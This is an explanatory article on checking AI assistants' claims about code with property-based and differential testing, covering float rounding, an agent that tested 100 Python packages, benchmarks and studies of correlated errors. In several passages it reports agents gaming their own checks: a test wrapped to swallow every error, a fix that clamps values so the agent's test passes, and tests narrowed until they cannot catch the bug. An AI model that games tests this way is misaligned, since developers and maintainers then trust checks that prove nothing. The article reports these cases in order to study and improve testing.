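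Halves are also useful because computers store them exactly, unlike most decimal fractions. In an example from Python's documentation, `round(2.675, 2)` returns 2.67 instead of the expected 2.68 because the stored value is slightly below 2.675, so it is not an exact tie. If a generator used decimals like this as ties, many of them would not be exact ties.

Python's rule avoids a bias. The numbers 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 average 2. JavaScript rounds them to 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5, while Python rounds them to 0, 2, 2 and 4, which average 2. A developer wrote to Python's developer mailing list doubting that this reason justified differing from so many other languages, and showed Node rounding 2.5 to 3. Python 2 rounded halves away from zero, so the assistant's claim was true of positive halves in that version. Old code and old answers on the web may still reflect that behaviour.

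The developer also has to decide what counts as the same result. For −0.5, JavaScript returns −0, which compares as equal to 0, so the test passes. For "not a number" and infinity, JavaScript returns the input, while Python raises an error. The generator above never produces those values. If her program can receive them, she should add them to the generator, and the claim will then fail for a reason unrelated to ties.

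### A hand-written reference with a bug

Node may not be available on the machine that runs the tests. The developer, or the assistant, might then replace it with a short formula that also rounds halves up:

```python
import math

def js_round(x):
    return math.floor(x + 0.5)
```

`math.floor` returns the largest whole number that is not above its input. `math.floor(x + 0.5)` agrees with `Math.round` for every value of k/2 in the test, so it can be used to refute the assistant's claim just as well. But it is wrong for 0.49999999999999994, where it returns 1 and JavaScript should return 0.

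The error comes from the addition. Python and JavaScript store such numbers as doubles, a 64-bit format in which the gaps between neighbouring values grow as the numbers get larger. This input is the largest double below 0.5, equal to 0.5 − 2⁻⁵⁴. Adding 0.5 should give 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴, but just below 1 the doubles are 2⁻⁵³ apart. The exact sum lies halfway between 1 − 2⁻⁵³ and 1, and the computer rounds it to 1, so the floor is also 1.

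Comments in Dart's *round test* (2013), a test file for Google's programming language Dart, give 9007199254740991 as another failing input. It is already a whole number, but adding 0.5 gives 9007199254740992. The same happens to every odd whole number between 2⁵² and 2⁵³. A generator of ordinary prices will never trigger either problem, so a developer could use the formula for years without noticing.

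If she did test an extreme input, the faulty reference would cause a false alarm. Python's `round` correctly returns 0 for 0.49999999999999994, as JavaScript should, but the reference would return 1, so the test would report a difference. If the code under test used the same formula as the reference, both sides would return 1 and the comparison would pass despite the shared error.

The formula has misled people who write JavaScript engines, the programs that run the language. A note in an older edition of the standard equated `Math.round(x)` with `Math.floor(x + 0.5)` except for −0 and numbers from −0.5 up to 0. Cowlishaw's *Buglet in ES3 Math.round description* pointed out that the note was wrong for 0.49999999999999994. He thought this was not critical, because the note was only explanatory and the rule was correct. But TC39's *20.2.2.28 Math.round*, a later report to the committee that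 maintains the standard, lists four engines that followed the note instead of the rule, including those of Internet Explorer 11, Safari and Firefox. The committee corrected the note, and the current version includes a warning about rounding in `x + 0.5`.

A developer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found that the project already had a test for this exact input. The test expected the answer 1, so a correct implementation would have failed it. The developer then wrote a program to check the formula on every double small enough that adding 0.5 changes it. At the time of writing, the program had found no other counterexample.

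A real engine can be wrong too. In 2018, a user called corydoras reported the same wrong answer in Safari's engine, and its developers fixed it. The error appeared there again in April 2026, and parkjuny traced it in *Incorrect Math.round Result via floor(x+0.5) JIT Fast Path* to the part of the engine that recompiles frequently used code to make it faster. The faster code used `floor(x + 0.5)` if the program needed only an integer. A test program printed 0 for this input at first and 1 after calling the function 200,000 times. The developers fixed this in May 2026.

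Node uses a different engine, so that bug doesn't affect the comparison above. But the test would miss a similar bug in Node, because it starts a new copy of Node for each value and never runs the function often enough to reach the optimised code. A developer who suspects this kind of bug would need to send many values to one running copy.

The bug report also describes a formula that works. It rounds up first and subtracts 1 if that went too far:

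```python
def js_round(x):
    n = math.ceil(x)
    return n - 1 if n - 0.5 > x else n
```

For 0.49999999999999994, `n` is 1. Since 0.5 is greater than x, the function returns 0. For 2.5, `n` is 3, and 2.5 is not greater than 2.5, so the function returns 3. Even so, before relying on this version, the developer should compare it with Node on halves, numbers next to halves and very large numbers.

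### Drafting and recording a check

Hypothesis includes the ghostwriter, a tool that drafts tests using simple heuristics rather than a language model. The command `hypothesis write --equivalent`, followed by the names of two Python functions, generates a test that checks whether both return the same result. For the rounding claim, the developer would give it `round` and a wrapper such as `js_round`. She would still have to choose inputs relevant to the claim.

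A language model can also draft the test, but she should read the test's generator closely. The Hypothesis developers found that models tend to add needless restrictions, such as a maximum list length when the property should hold for lists of any length. Explicitly telling the models not to do this reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

A short record lets someone else repeat the check, or lets the developer repeat it after an upgrade. For these two claims it could look like this:

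| Entry | Path claim | Rounding claim |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Exact versions of Python and Hypothesis | The same, plus the exact version of Node |
| Platform | POSIX path rules, through `posixpath` | Operating system and processor type |
| Generator | Non-empty strings of `a`, `b`, `.` and `/` | k/2 for whole k from −1,000 to 1,000 |
| Seed | The number that started the random draws | The number that started the random draws |
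| Verdict | False: `/` gives `/`, as documented | False: 0.5 gives 0 in Python and 1 in JavaScript, as documented |

Path handling depends on the platform because Windows has different rules. On Windows, a piece such as `\foo` replaces the folders before it but keeps the drive letter. Python includes the Windows rules as `ntpath`, which the developer can import and test on Linux. Path handling also depends on the Python version. Since 3.13, `isabs`, which checks whether a path is absolute, no longer returns true for a Windows path that begins with a single slash.

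The seed reproduces the draws only with the same test and the same version of Hypothesis, so the developer should also save the counterexample. Adding `@example("/")` above the path test makes Hypothesis try that name on every run. If a check finds no counterexample, the verdict should give the number of tests and the range of inputs instead of calling the claim true.

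## An agent that tests 100 Python packages against their documentation

Writing a good property for every function in a library would take a developer a long time. In October 2025, Maaz and colleagues presented an agent that does this work. It reads a library's code and documentation, infers rules that the library should follow, and searches for inputs that break them. The researchers ran it on 100 Python packages, and it wrote 984 bug reports.

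Each rule the agent infers is a claim about how the library behaves. The agent infers it from the code, the documentation and general knowledge, much as an assistant does when answering a developer's question. It then tests the claim by running the library.

### The agent's six steps

The agent consists of a long written prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. For this study, it used the model Claude Opus 4.1. The user names a function, a file or a module, which is a part of a package that programs can import separately. The agent then works through six steps:

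1. It determines what kind of target it has.
2. It reads the documentation, the source code and the parameters of each function.
3. It proposes properties and looks at the code that calls each function, to learn which inputs the function expects.
4. It turns the properties into Hypothesis tests.
5. It runs the tests and examines the results.
6. It reports any failure it considers a bug, with the test, the failing input, a short script that reproduces the problem and, if possible, a fix.

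Much of the prompt is meant to prevent false alarms. The agent may test only properties that are stated in the library's documentation or comments, or implied by how other code uses the library. After a failure, the agent has to check whether it is repeatable, whether a real user might supply that input and whether the library's developers ever promised the property. For example, if every caller checks a value before passing it on, a crash on an unchecked value does not count as a bug. When the agent decides that a failure is a false alarm, it changes the property or restricts the generated inputs and tries again.

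The agent also has to examine tests that pass. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

### Negative numbers from NumPy

NumPy's function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The user supplies the distribution's mean and a second parameter, the scale. The agent tested the function with very large means. In simplified form, its test was:

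```python
@given(st.floats(1e8, 1e15), st.floats(0.1, 10))
def test_wald(mean, scale):
    samples = numpy.random.wald(mean, scale, size=1000)
    assert (samples >= 0).all()
```

The test failed for a mean of 100,000,000 and a scale of about 1.1, because some samples were negative. Maaz and colleagues traced this to catastrophic cancellation, which happens when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers and little remains except their rounding errors. A common formula for Wald samples shows how it can arise:

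x = μ + (μ / 2λ) × (w − √(w² + 4λw)), where w = μz²

Here μ is the mean, λ is the scale and z is a random number from the normal distribution. The sample is either x or μ²/x, so a negative x always gives a negative sample.

When μ = 100,000,000, λ = 1 and z = 2, w is 400,000,000 and the square root is about 400,000,001.999999995. Doubles of this size are about 0.00000006 apart, so the computer rounds the root to 400,000,002, and the bracket becomes −2 instead of −1.999999995. Multiplying the bracket by 50,000,000 turns this error into 0.25, so x comes out as 0 instead of 0.25. For slightly different values of z, rounding inside the square root occasionally moves the root to the next double, which makes x about −3.

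The agent suggested replacing negative samples with zero. That would have passed its own test, which accepts zero, but left the other inaccurate samples unchanged. Maaz and colleagues instead rewrote the calculation. NumPy's maintainers found that the new version's relative error was smaller by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and they merged it.

### A false alarm about Easter

The agent's report on python-dateutil's `easter()` function, which the maintainers said worked as intended, concerned the year 2480. The function offers three methods of calculating the date of Easter, and the agent expected each to give a Sunday in March or April. Method 1 gave 19 April, which Python identified as a Friday. Method 2 gave 5 May, which is a Sunday, but the agent objected that Easter can't fall in May.

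The two dates are the same day. Method 1 uses the Julian calendar, which will be 16 days behind the modern Gregorian calendar in 2480. Adding 16 days to 19 April gives 5 May. Python gave Friday as the weekday for the first date because it treats every date as Gregorian. The agent's rule about March and April was also wrong, because it holds for Western Easter but not for Orthodox Easter, which fell on 5 May in 2024.

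The report's test also ignored every error, including those Python raises when a check fails, so the test as printed could never have failed. The report's evidence came from a separate script that printed the dates. A maintainer who received such a report would have to check the property, the test and the calendar arithmetic before dismissing it.

### Deciding what a failure means

If a failure is repeatable and the input is valid, the agent's claim misdescribes what the installed library does, whether or not the library has a bug. A developer would have been wrong to assume that `wald` never returns negative numbers, or that `easter()` always returns a date that Python recognises as a Sunday.

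Someone has to compare the library's actual behaviour with its documented and intended behaviour to decide what needs correcting. If the property is documented and the maintainers intended it, the code is wrong. If the maintainers consider the code correct but the documentation contradicts it, they should correct the documentation. If nobody promised the property, the agent's claim was mistaken.

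Maaz and colleagues reported five of the agent's findings to the maintainers. The table also includes `LookupDict`, which they did not report.

| Function or class | The agent's claim | Outcome | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wald` in NumPy | Samples are never negative | Maintainers merged a fix | The code |
| `slice_dictionary` in aws-lambda-powertools | Joining the pieces of a split dictionary restores the original | Maintainers merged a fix | The code, which returned the first piece repeatedly |
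| `calculate_label_colors` in tokenizers | The result is a valid colour code for a web page | Maintainers merged a fix | The code, which left out a closing bracket |
| `item_hash` in cloudformation-cli-java-plugin | Different lists give different hashes | The researchers submitted a fix | Both the code and the claim |
| `easter` in python-dateutil | The date is always a Sunday | Maintainers said the behaviour was intended | The claim |
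| `LookupDict` in `requests` | It works like a dictionary | A maintainer had already said that it was not meant to | The claim |

The `item_hash` case shows that a mistaken claim can still expose a real bug. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data, for instance to recognise duplicates. The function gave every list the same hash because of a mistake in a line meant to sort the list. But the attempt to sort suggests that the developers wanted lists with the same items in a different order to share a hash. The agent's suggested fix keeps the sorting, so [0, 1] and [1, 0] would still get the same hash, and the agent's own test, which requires their hashes to differ, would still fail.

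### Properties copied from faulty code

An agent that reads the source code may infer the properties it tests from what the code does, including its mistakes. A test based on a mistake will pass, so it won't reveal the bug. Earlier research found that language models were prone to this. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, on code from 24 Java projects. They gave the models both correct code and code with planted bugs, and asked them to judge or write the line of a test that states the expected result.

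The models mostly described what the code did instead of what it was meant to do. Their accuracy was below 50% in some cases, though they were better at writing expected results than at judging them. Meaningful names in the tests helped, which suggests the models inferred part of the intended behaviour from the names.

These models are now old, but the problem persists. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in the code of 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the projects' existing tests missed, then gave a model the faulty code and had it write tests for the change. Depending on the library, between 8% and 17% of its tests required the faulty behaviour, so they would fail once someone corrected the code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

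The method partly explains this result. Like existing tools of this kind, the system revised each test until it passed on the faulty code or ran out of attempts. Maaz and colleagues' agent looks for failures and has to justify each property with evidence that the library is meant to satisfy it, so it should copy fewer bugs into its tests. It can still copy them when the code is the only evidence.

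### How many of the reports were valid

The 100 packages were 15 from Python's standard library, 15 well-known ones such as NumPy and pandas, and 70 drawn at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules, and it reported at least one bug in 84% of them. The agent ran for 136.6 hours and cost $5,474, or $5.56 per bug report.

The researchers couldn't check all 984 reports, so they had Opus 4.1 score them and excluded the lowest-scoring fifth. Two of the researchers then reviewed 50 of the remaining reports, judging whether each bug was valid and whether they would report it to the maintainers. After discussing their disagreements, they considered 56% valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% both valid and worth reporting (19% to 45%).

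The judging was difficult. Before the discussion, the two reviewers' agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither was an expert on all the libraries. According to the paper, the researchers chose the 50 reports at random, but in the blog post they say they selected them manually. If the selection was manual, the confidence intervals are not reliable.

At $5.56 per report, with 56% of reports valid, each valid bug cost $9.93 to find. Maaz and colleagues call this an upper bound, because developers who know a library could aim the agent better. But the 56% excludes the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports. If none of those were valid, the share across all reports would be about 45% and the cost per valid bug about $12.40. Neither cost includes the time people spent checking the reports.

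The researchers then wrote a better scoring guide and had the model score every report again. Of the 21 reports with full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were also worth reporting. Keeping only those 21 removed most false alarms, but it probably discarded most of the useful reports too. If 32% of the top four-fifths were worth reporting, about 250 reports were, and the filter kept 17 of them.

### Bugs planted in 40 libraries

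Nobody knows how many bugs the agent missed in those 100 packages. To measure that, researchers have to plant bugs. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs, grouped into 100 problems, in 40 Python libraries. They chose bugs that contradict the documentation but are seldom triggered by ordinary random inputs, and made sure each library's existing tests still passed.

An agent received the faulty library and its documentation, then wrote tests. It got credit for a bug if one of its tests failed with the bug present and passed once the researchers removed it. Eight models tried every problem three times with each of two prompts. One prompt asked in general terms for a test that exposes a bug, while the other required Hypothesis and described useful kinds of properties to test.

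| Model | Bugs found, general prompt | Bugs found, property-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-30B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The property-based prompt helped some of the weaker models most. The declines for DeepSeek and Grok are small enough that chance could explain them. The newest of these models appeared in February 2026, and later ones probably do better. For instance, Luu found in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra's random tests exercised code more effectively than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

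The hardest bugs appeared only after a particular sequence of calls. On average, the models found 51% of these, compared with 66% of bugs that depended on a single condition. Every model missed the same two sequence-dependent bugs in at least two of its three runs.

Jing and colleagues also examined samples of the failed attempts. With the general prompt, 59% of the failures came from tests that checked for the wrong result. With the property-based prompt, the main problem was the inputs. In 31% of the failures, the agent's use of `assume()`, a Hypothesis function that discards unwanted inputs, excluded the inputs that trigger the bug. In another 31%, its generator covered the wrong range.

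Restricting the inputs helps avoid false alarms, but it can also hide bugs. Maaz and colleagues told their agent to prefer a generator that misses some valid inputs over one that produces invalid ones, and said that covering 90% of valid inputs was enough. The agent would miss any bug that only the remaining 10% trigger.

When the agent tested real libraries, it could not assume that a mismatch between the code and the documentation was a bug in the code. Jing and colleagues could, because they had planted the bugs themselves. Their scores therefore measure how many bugs an agent finds, but not how often it would mistake intended behaviour for a bug.

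Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in older versions of four programs by reviewing their code and submitting inputs that might trigger them. It found 11 when it had to infer the rule that the program broke, and 20 when the researchers supplied the rule. Some of these bugs may have been in the model's training data, so the figures may overstate what it could find in unfamiliar code. The gap still suggests that inferring the rule was harder for the model than finding an input that breaks it.

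### From Python libraries to compilers and databases

Python libraries are convenient to test because a test can call their functions directly. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried Maaz and colleagues' agent on ten programs in five domains, using the newer model Claude Opus 5. Many of these programs take text in their own language, such as database queries or C code, so the researchers supplied a short program that ran each one and returned its output. The agent wrote the properties and generators.

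One of its tests used Python's `replace` as the reference for `SUBSTITUTE`, a function in the database ArangoDB that replaces one piece of text with another. When the original text was empty, `SUBSTITUTE` returned null and a warning instead of an empty string. ArangoDB's developers confirmed the bug and merged a fix the next day.

Naziri and colleagues sent the maintainers 180 bug reports from tests like this one. The maintainers confirmed 109 of them, including 44 that duplicated reports other people had filed. The researchers counted a duplicate only if the earlier report appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have been trained on it. Of the other 136 reports, maintainers had confirmed 65 and fixed 23 of those when the researchers published their results in October 2026.

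| Domain | Programs | Reports | New and confirmed | Duplicates | Rejected | No decision yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning libraries | JAX, PyTorch | 50 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Engines that run language models | vLLM, SGLang | 66 | 8 | 36 | 1 | 21 |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, ArangoDB | 32 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| System software | OpenSSH, cronie | 18 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Compilers | GCC, Clang | 14 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

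Maintainers rejected only three reports, partly because another AI agent first discarded the failures it considered false, and the researchers then read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 failures that had not gone through these checks, only 9 were real bugs, so the true share is probably between 17% and 48%. Some of the false failures came from tests that expected a particular result where the documentation did not specify one.

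The method works best where documentation is good. Naziri and colleagues found that 78% of the agent's tests checked properties stated in documentation, and 14% checked properties taken from code. For the engines that run language models, the share from documentation was only 56%. Most of the 180 reported bugs were wrong results, which a tool that looks only for crashes would have missed. Only 24 were crashes, uncaught errors or programs that stopped responding.

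Some documented behaviour was hard to observe. The job scheduler cronie reads a file in which each line is either a setting or a job. Its manual explains how to tell them apart, but the program doesn't show how it has read a line. The agent used cronie's limit of 1,000 settings to find out. It wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as another setting.

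Some of the agent's tests also could not detect bugs they should have caught. One test of PostgreSQL discarded every query that the database rejected, so it could not detect when PostgreSQL wrongly rejected a valid query. In PyTorch, the agent reported a bug in `ifftshift` but stopped its final test from generating the inputs that had revealed the bug, so that test could not detect it.

On the two compilers and PostgreSQL, the agent's tests reached 73% to 85% as many code branches as the leading specialised tool for each. One of those tools, MetaMut, found 23 compiler crashes and the agent found 4, with no overlap. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with the specialised tool supplying the inputs and the language model supplying the properties.

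### The burden on maintainers

Agents can now produce reports faster than maintainers can deal with them. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, announced an open-source property-based testing library for coding agents in November 2026. The company claims in *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) that it used the library to find 535 previously unknown bugs across 26 systems.

Three weeks earlier, its developer had questioned how useful such work was in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026). He wrote that he had filed more than 500 bug reports in a month, after checking as many as he could himself. He worried that many of the bugs were so obscure that no user would ever encounter them, and that fixing them would take time from features people wanted. He was less concerned about false reports, because he recalled only one case in which he and the maintainers had to discuss whether the behaviour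 was a bug.

Keles argues that a person can usually confirm a bug from a short example, but that a fix may take hundreds of lines and require a choice between several designs. He concludes that testing is most valuable during development, and that people who test finished software should report selectively. Other people had independently found the 44 duplicate bugs in Naziri and colleagues' study, which is some evidence against this view, but some of those people may also have been using AI agents.

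Real bugs can be a burden too. In a post covered in Phoronix's *PostgreSQL 19 Running Behind Schedule Due To AI/LLM Burden*, Robert Haas, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, blamed AI for the delay of version 19. He wrote that developers had many more bugs to fix, and that people still had to review the fixes that language models drafted. Security problems and bugs in older versions also took time away from reviewing the new one. Version 19 came out on 19 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *PostgreSQL 19 Released*, about eight weeks later in the year than version 18. Keles wrote that he might be partly responsible for the delay.

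Maaz and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the time and money needed to find each worthwhile bug. In a later phase of their work, they paid three experts to check the most serious bugs, which took an average of one hour per bug. If maintainers spent an hour on every report and 32% were worth having, they would spend about three hours per worthwhile bug. Finding it with the agent would cost about $17. Sending only reports with the maximum score would cut the maintainers' time to about 1.2 hours per worthwhile bug, but they would never hear about most of the other worthwhile bugs.

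The people who run the agent can take on this work themselves. In the later phase, Maaz and colleagues discarded any bug that one of the three experts was unsure about and checked the rest again before contacting the maintainers.

A developer who is only checking an assistant's claim has less need to involve the maintainers. If her program needs positive samples and `wald` returns a negative one, she can change her own code immediately. She needs the maintainers only if she wants the library fixed or can't tell from the documentation whether the behaviour is intended.

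## References written by the same model as the code

The agent that Maaz and colleagues used to find bugs in existing packages could run each package and read its documentation. A developer who asks an assistant to write something new may have no package to run or documentation to read. The easiest reference to get is then more output from the same model, such as a second version of the program, a set of expected results or a list of properties. But the model may make the same mistake in the reference as in the code.

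### Naming a testing technique in the prompt

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026), Luu measured whether AI agents write better code when a developer tells them which testing technique to use. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to implement the Zstd data compression format in Rust, working from its public standard. Most prompts added one short instruction, such as "Use property-based testing" or "Use QuickCheck".

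Luu compared 26 prompts (one with no added instruction) and four longer sets of instructions, which programmers call skills. He ran each one 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a higher level. A run counted as a success only if the program passed every held-out test. On average, about 63% of runs succeeded at medium effort and 77% at the higher level.

The table gives the places of some of the 30 conditions, from best to worst.

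| Added instruction | Place out of 30 | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Luu's own skill | 1 | Wrote somewhat better random tests, but rarely made the independent checks it asked for |
| Property-based testing | 2 | All chose the Rust library proptest, and their tests sometimes found bugs |
| Proptest | 3 | Wrote mostly weak tests, though shrinking sometimes helped |
| None | 9 | Wrote ordinary tests with fixed inputs |
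| Fuzzing | 15 | Mostly fed the program random bytes, which it rejected |
| QuickCheck | 25 | Wrote very simple tests, with only one property in 63 of 160 runs |
| Differential testing | 28 | Wrote the same code twice |

The differential-testing prompt came third from last, doing slightly better than average at the higher effort level and far worse at medium. In 135 of the 160 runs, the agent did something that might count as differential testing, but no agent built two full implementations, and most of the comparisons were trivial. Where a comparison could have caught a bug, the agent had usually put the same bug in both versions.

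Luu sometimes gets more independent versions by starting agents in separate contexts, so that they can't see each other's work. The agents seldom did this by themselves. He also asked them to audit their finished code. In 151 of 160 runs, the agent claimed to have found an issue and changed the code, but it often repeated its original mistake in the audit. The 42 runs that used a separate agent for the audit did worse than the others, perhaps because those programs already had problems.

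Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking of the prompts. With 160 runs and a success rate near 70%, chance alone can move a result by about 7 percentage points in either direction. QuickCheck and proptest are both property-based testing libraries, but they ranked 25th and 3rd, so naming the general technique doesn't determine the result. The two prompts that led agents to use proptest ranked next to each other, which is some evidence that proptest's good result was more than luck.

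The agents' behaviour is more informative than the ranking. Random bytes almost never form a valid compressed file, so a test that uses them mostly exercises the code that rejects bad input. Of the 160 agents told to use fuzzing, only 10 generated random inputs with a valid structure, and 5 of those 10 agents found real bugs.

### Test inputs that hide a bug

A Zstd decoder has to read some streams of bits in the opposite direction from the one the encoder wrote them in, and the agents often got this wrong. If the bits are 1011, reading them in the wrong direction gives 1101, so a test that checks the result will expose the mistake. But the bits 1001 are the same in both directions, so a decoder that reads them the wrong way still gives the right answer.

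In one run with Luu's own skill, the agent identified the reversal as a risk. It worked out the expected result separately and audited its code, then tested the code with a palindrome. The test passed, but the program failed the held-out tests.

Random bits would rarely have hidden this mistake, since only one in 256 strings of 16 bits is a palindrome. But the test also needs a trustworthy expected result. A round-trip test might miss the error, because the data comes back unchanged if the encoder and the decoder both leave out the reversal. Decoding a file compressed by the official `zstd` program would reveal it.

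Other tests had the same weakness. Zstd can split data into four streams, and a program may mix up their order. Some agents tested this feature with four identical streams, so the order made no difference. Luu found that agents told to write their tests before the code were more likely to write such tests, even though they wrote about twice as many tests overall.

Another common mistake involved a formula that adds 32,512 to a two-byte number. Many agents used the "or" operation instead, which sets the bits of 32,512 in the number without adding. For 256, the correct result is 32,768, but "or" gives 32,512. The two operations agree only when the number's high byte is 0 or 128, so "or" is wrong for more than 99% of possible numbers. A test with a small number, such as 5, would still pass. Two versions that both used "or" would agree on every number, including the ones they both got wrong.

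Luu's skill is meant to prevent this by having the agent list likely mistakes and find an input for which the right and wrong readings give different results. It recommends asymmetric examples. A developer reading a test can do something similar by asking, for each mistake she thinks is likely, whether the test would still pass if the code contained it.

### The same experiment with GPT-6 Astra

When Luu repeated the Zstd task with GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, over 99% of runs at medium effort passed every held-out test. They cost about $1 each, compared with $3.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also used the techniques better, but almost every prompt had reached the maximum score, so the task could no longer show whether better testing improved the code.

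Luu therefore gave the agents a larger task, implementing Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. They worked on it for about 14 turns on average. No prompt led to a program that passed every test, so he compared the share of tests that the programs passed.

This time, many of the prompts that named a technique did better than the one that named none. The prompts for several property-based testing libraries finally led agents to write the kind of tests the technique is meant to produce. The differential testing prompt led them to examine tests and invariants in a way that, according to Luu, gave them a better "understanding" than the other prompts did. The prompt to write tests before the code again did poorly.

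These results are less certain than the Zstd ones, because Luu ran each prompt only 25 times. Even so, the experiment cost about $90,000 at list prices. The 25 runs without an added instruction may have been unlucky, which would make every other prompt look better than it was. He also knows from earlier experiments that trivial prompt changes, such as different capitalisation, can greatly change the results. He estimates that answering his remaining questions would take at least 100 times as many runs.

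The poor result for differential testing in September may therefore not apply to the newest models. The result was poor because comparing two programs from the same model can't reveal the errors they share, and developers who make such comparisons still face that limit.

### Why two versions can fail together

Suppose two versions of a program are each wrong on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of inputs. Exactly one is wrong on 18%, and comparing their outputs will show a difference on those inputs. If both versions contain the same bug and no others, they are wrong on the same 10% of inputs, and the comparison will show no differences.

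Errors can coincide even if nobody copied anything, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let e(x) be the chance that a newly written version is wrong on input x. Two separately written versions are then both wrong on that input with probability e(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both wrong) = p² + Var(e)

Here p is the average of e(x), and Var(e) is its variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee published this analysis in 1985.

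In each row of the next table, a version is wrong on 10% of inputs on average. The table assumes the worst case, in which two versions that are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

| Chance that a version is wrong | Both wrong | Versions disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every input | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 50% on a fifth of the inputs, 0% on the rest | 5% | 10% | 5.6% |
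| 100% on a tenth of the inputs, 0% on the rest | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Agreement is strong evidence of correctness in the top row, where it lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 1.2%, but it is no evidence in the bottom row. The developer can't tell from agreement alone which row applies to her.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people's errors are independent. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that they had tested extensively.

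The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places. They concluded that calculations based on independent errors overstate the combined reliability of several versions, but they did not conclude that using several versions is useless.

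Davis and Weyuker called for a pseudo-oracle written by a different team or in a different programming language. The experiment shows that using a different team doesn't guarantee independent errors. Programs from one language model also come from the same training data, and usually from the same prompt, so their errors probably coincide at least as often as the students' errors did.

### Choosing among many versions

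Generating more versions can help if most of them are right and the wrong ones differ from each other. AID, a 2024 tool by Kaibo Liu and colleagues, used this idea to test programs that had already passed their tests. A language model wrote several variants of each program. AID then chose inputs on which the variants gave different outputs, and used those outputs to work out what the program should have returned.

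*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, from May 2026, instead uses disagreements to choose which program to give the user. The method of He and colleagues, DiffCodeGen, has five steps:

1. The model writes 18 programs for one request. It receives either the same prompt 18 times or 18 rewordings, some of which reverse the order of the sentences or add an irrelevant remark.
2. A fuzzer runs one of the programs for a minute and saves the inputs that reach new parts of its code.
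3. DiffCodeGen runs all 18 programs on the saved inputs. It defines the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which their results differ.
4. It repeatedly merges the closest groups of programs until two groups remain.
5. From the larger group, it returns the program with the smallest total distance to the others.

The researchers tested this on two sets of tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved with a single program and with the program DiffCodeGen chose from 18 answers to the same prompt.

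| Model | Older set, one program | Older set, DiffCodeGen | Newer set, one program | Newer set, DiffCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.5% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.6% | 73.2% | 59.8% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47.4% | 54.4% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 54.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44.8% | 47.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4% | 38.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

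Every model improved, but all were small or older, and the gains may be smaller for the best current models. Most of the improvement came from the first few extra programs. With GPT-4.1 nano on the older set, four programs raised the score from 47.4% to 51.9%, and the next 14 added 2.5 percentage points.

DiffCodeGen's main advantage is speed, because it doesn't use a model to compare the programs. On GPT-4o mini, it took 22 minutes, while SkyCoder, which has the model write inputs for comparing the programs, took 9.9 hours. DiffCodeGen was also more accurate than SkyCoder on all seven models in that comparison. Another method, in which the programs vote on tests written by the model, did better than DiffCodeGen on one of the seven.

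The method depends on the majority being right. He et al. describe two cases in which it may confidently choose a wrong program. Most of the programs may be based on the same misconception, or the request may be ambiguous and the most common valid interpretation may not be what the user meant. DiffCodeGen may also treat correct programs as outliers if they use random numbers or the current time, because their outputs change from run to run.

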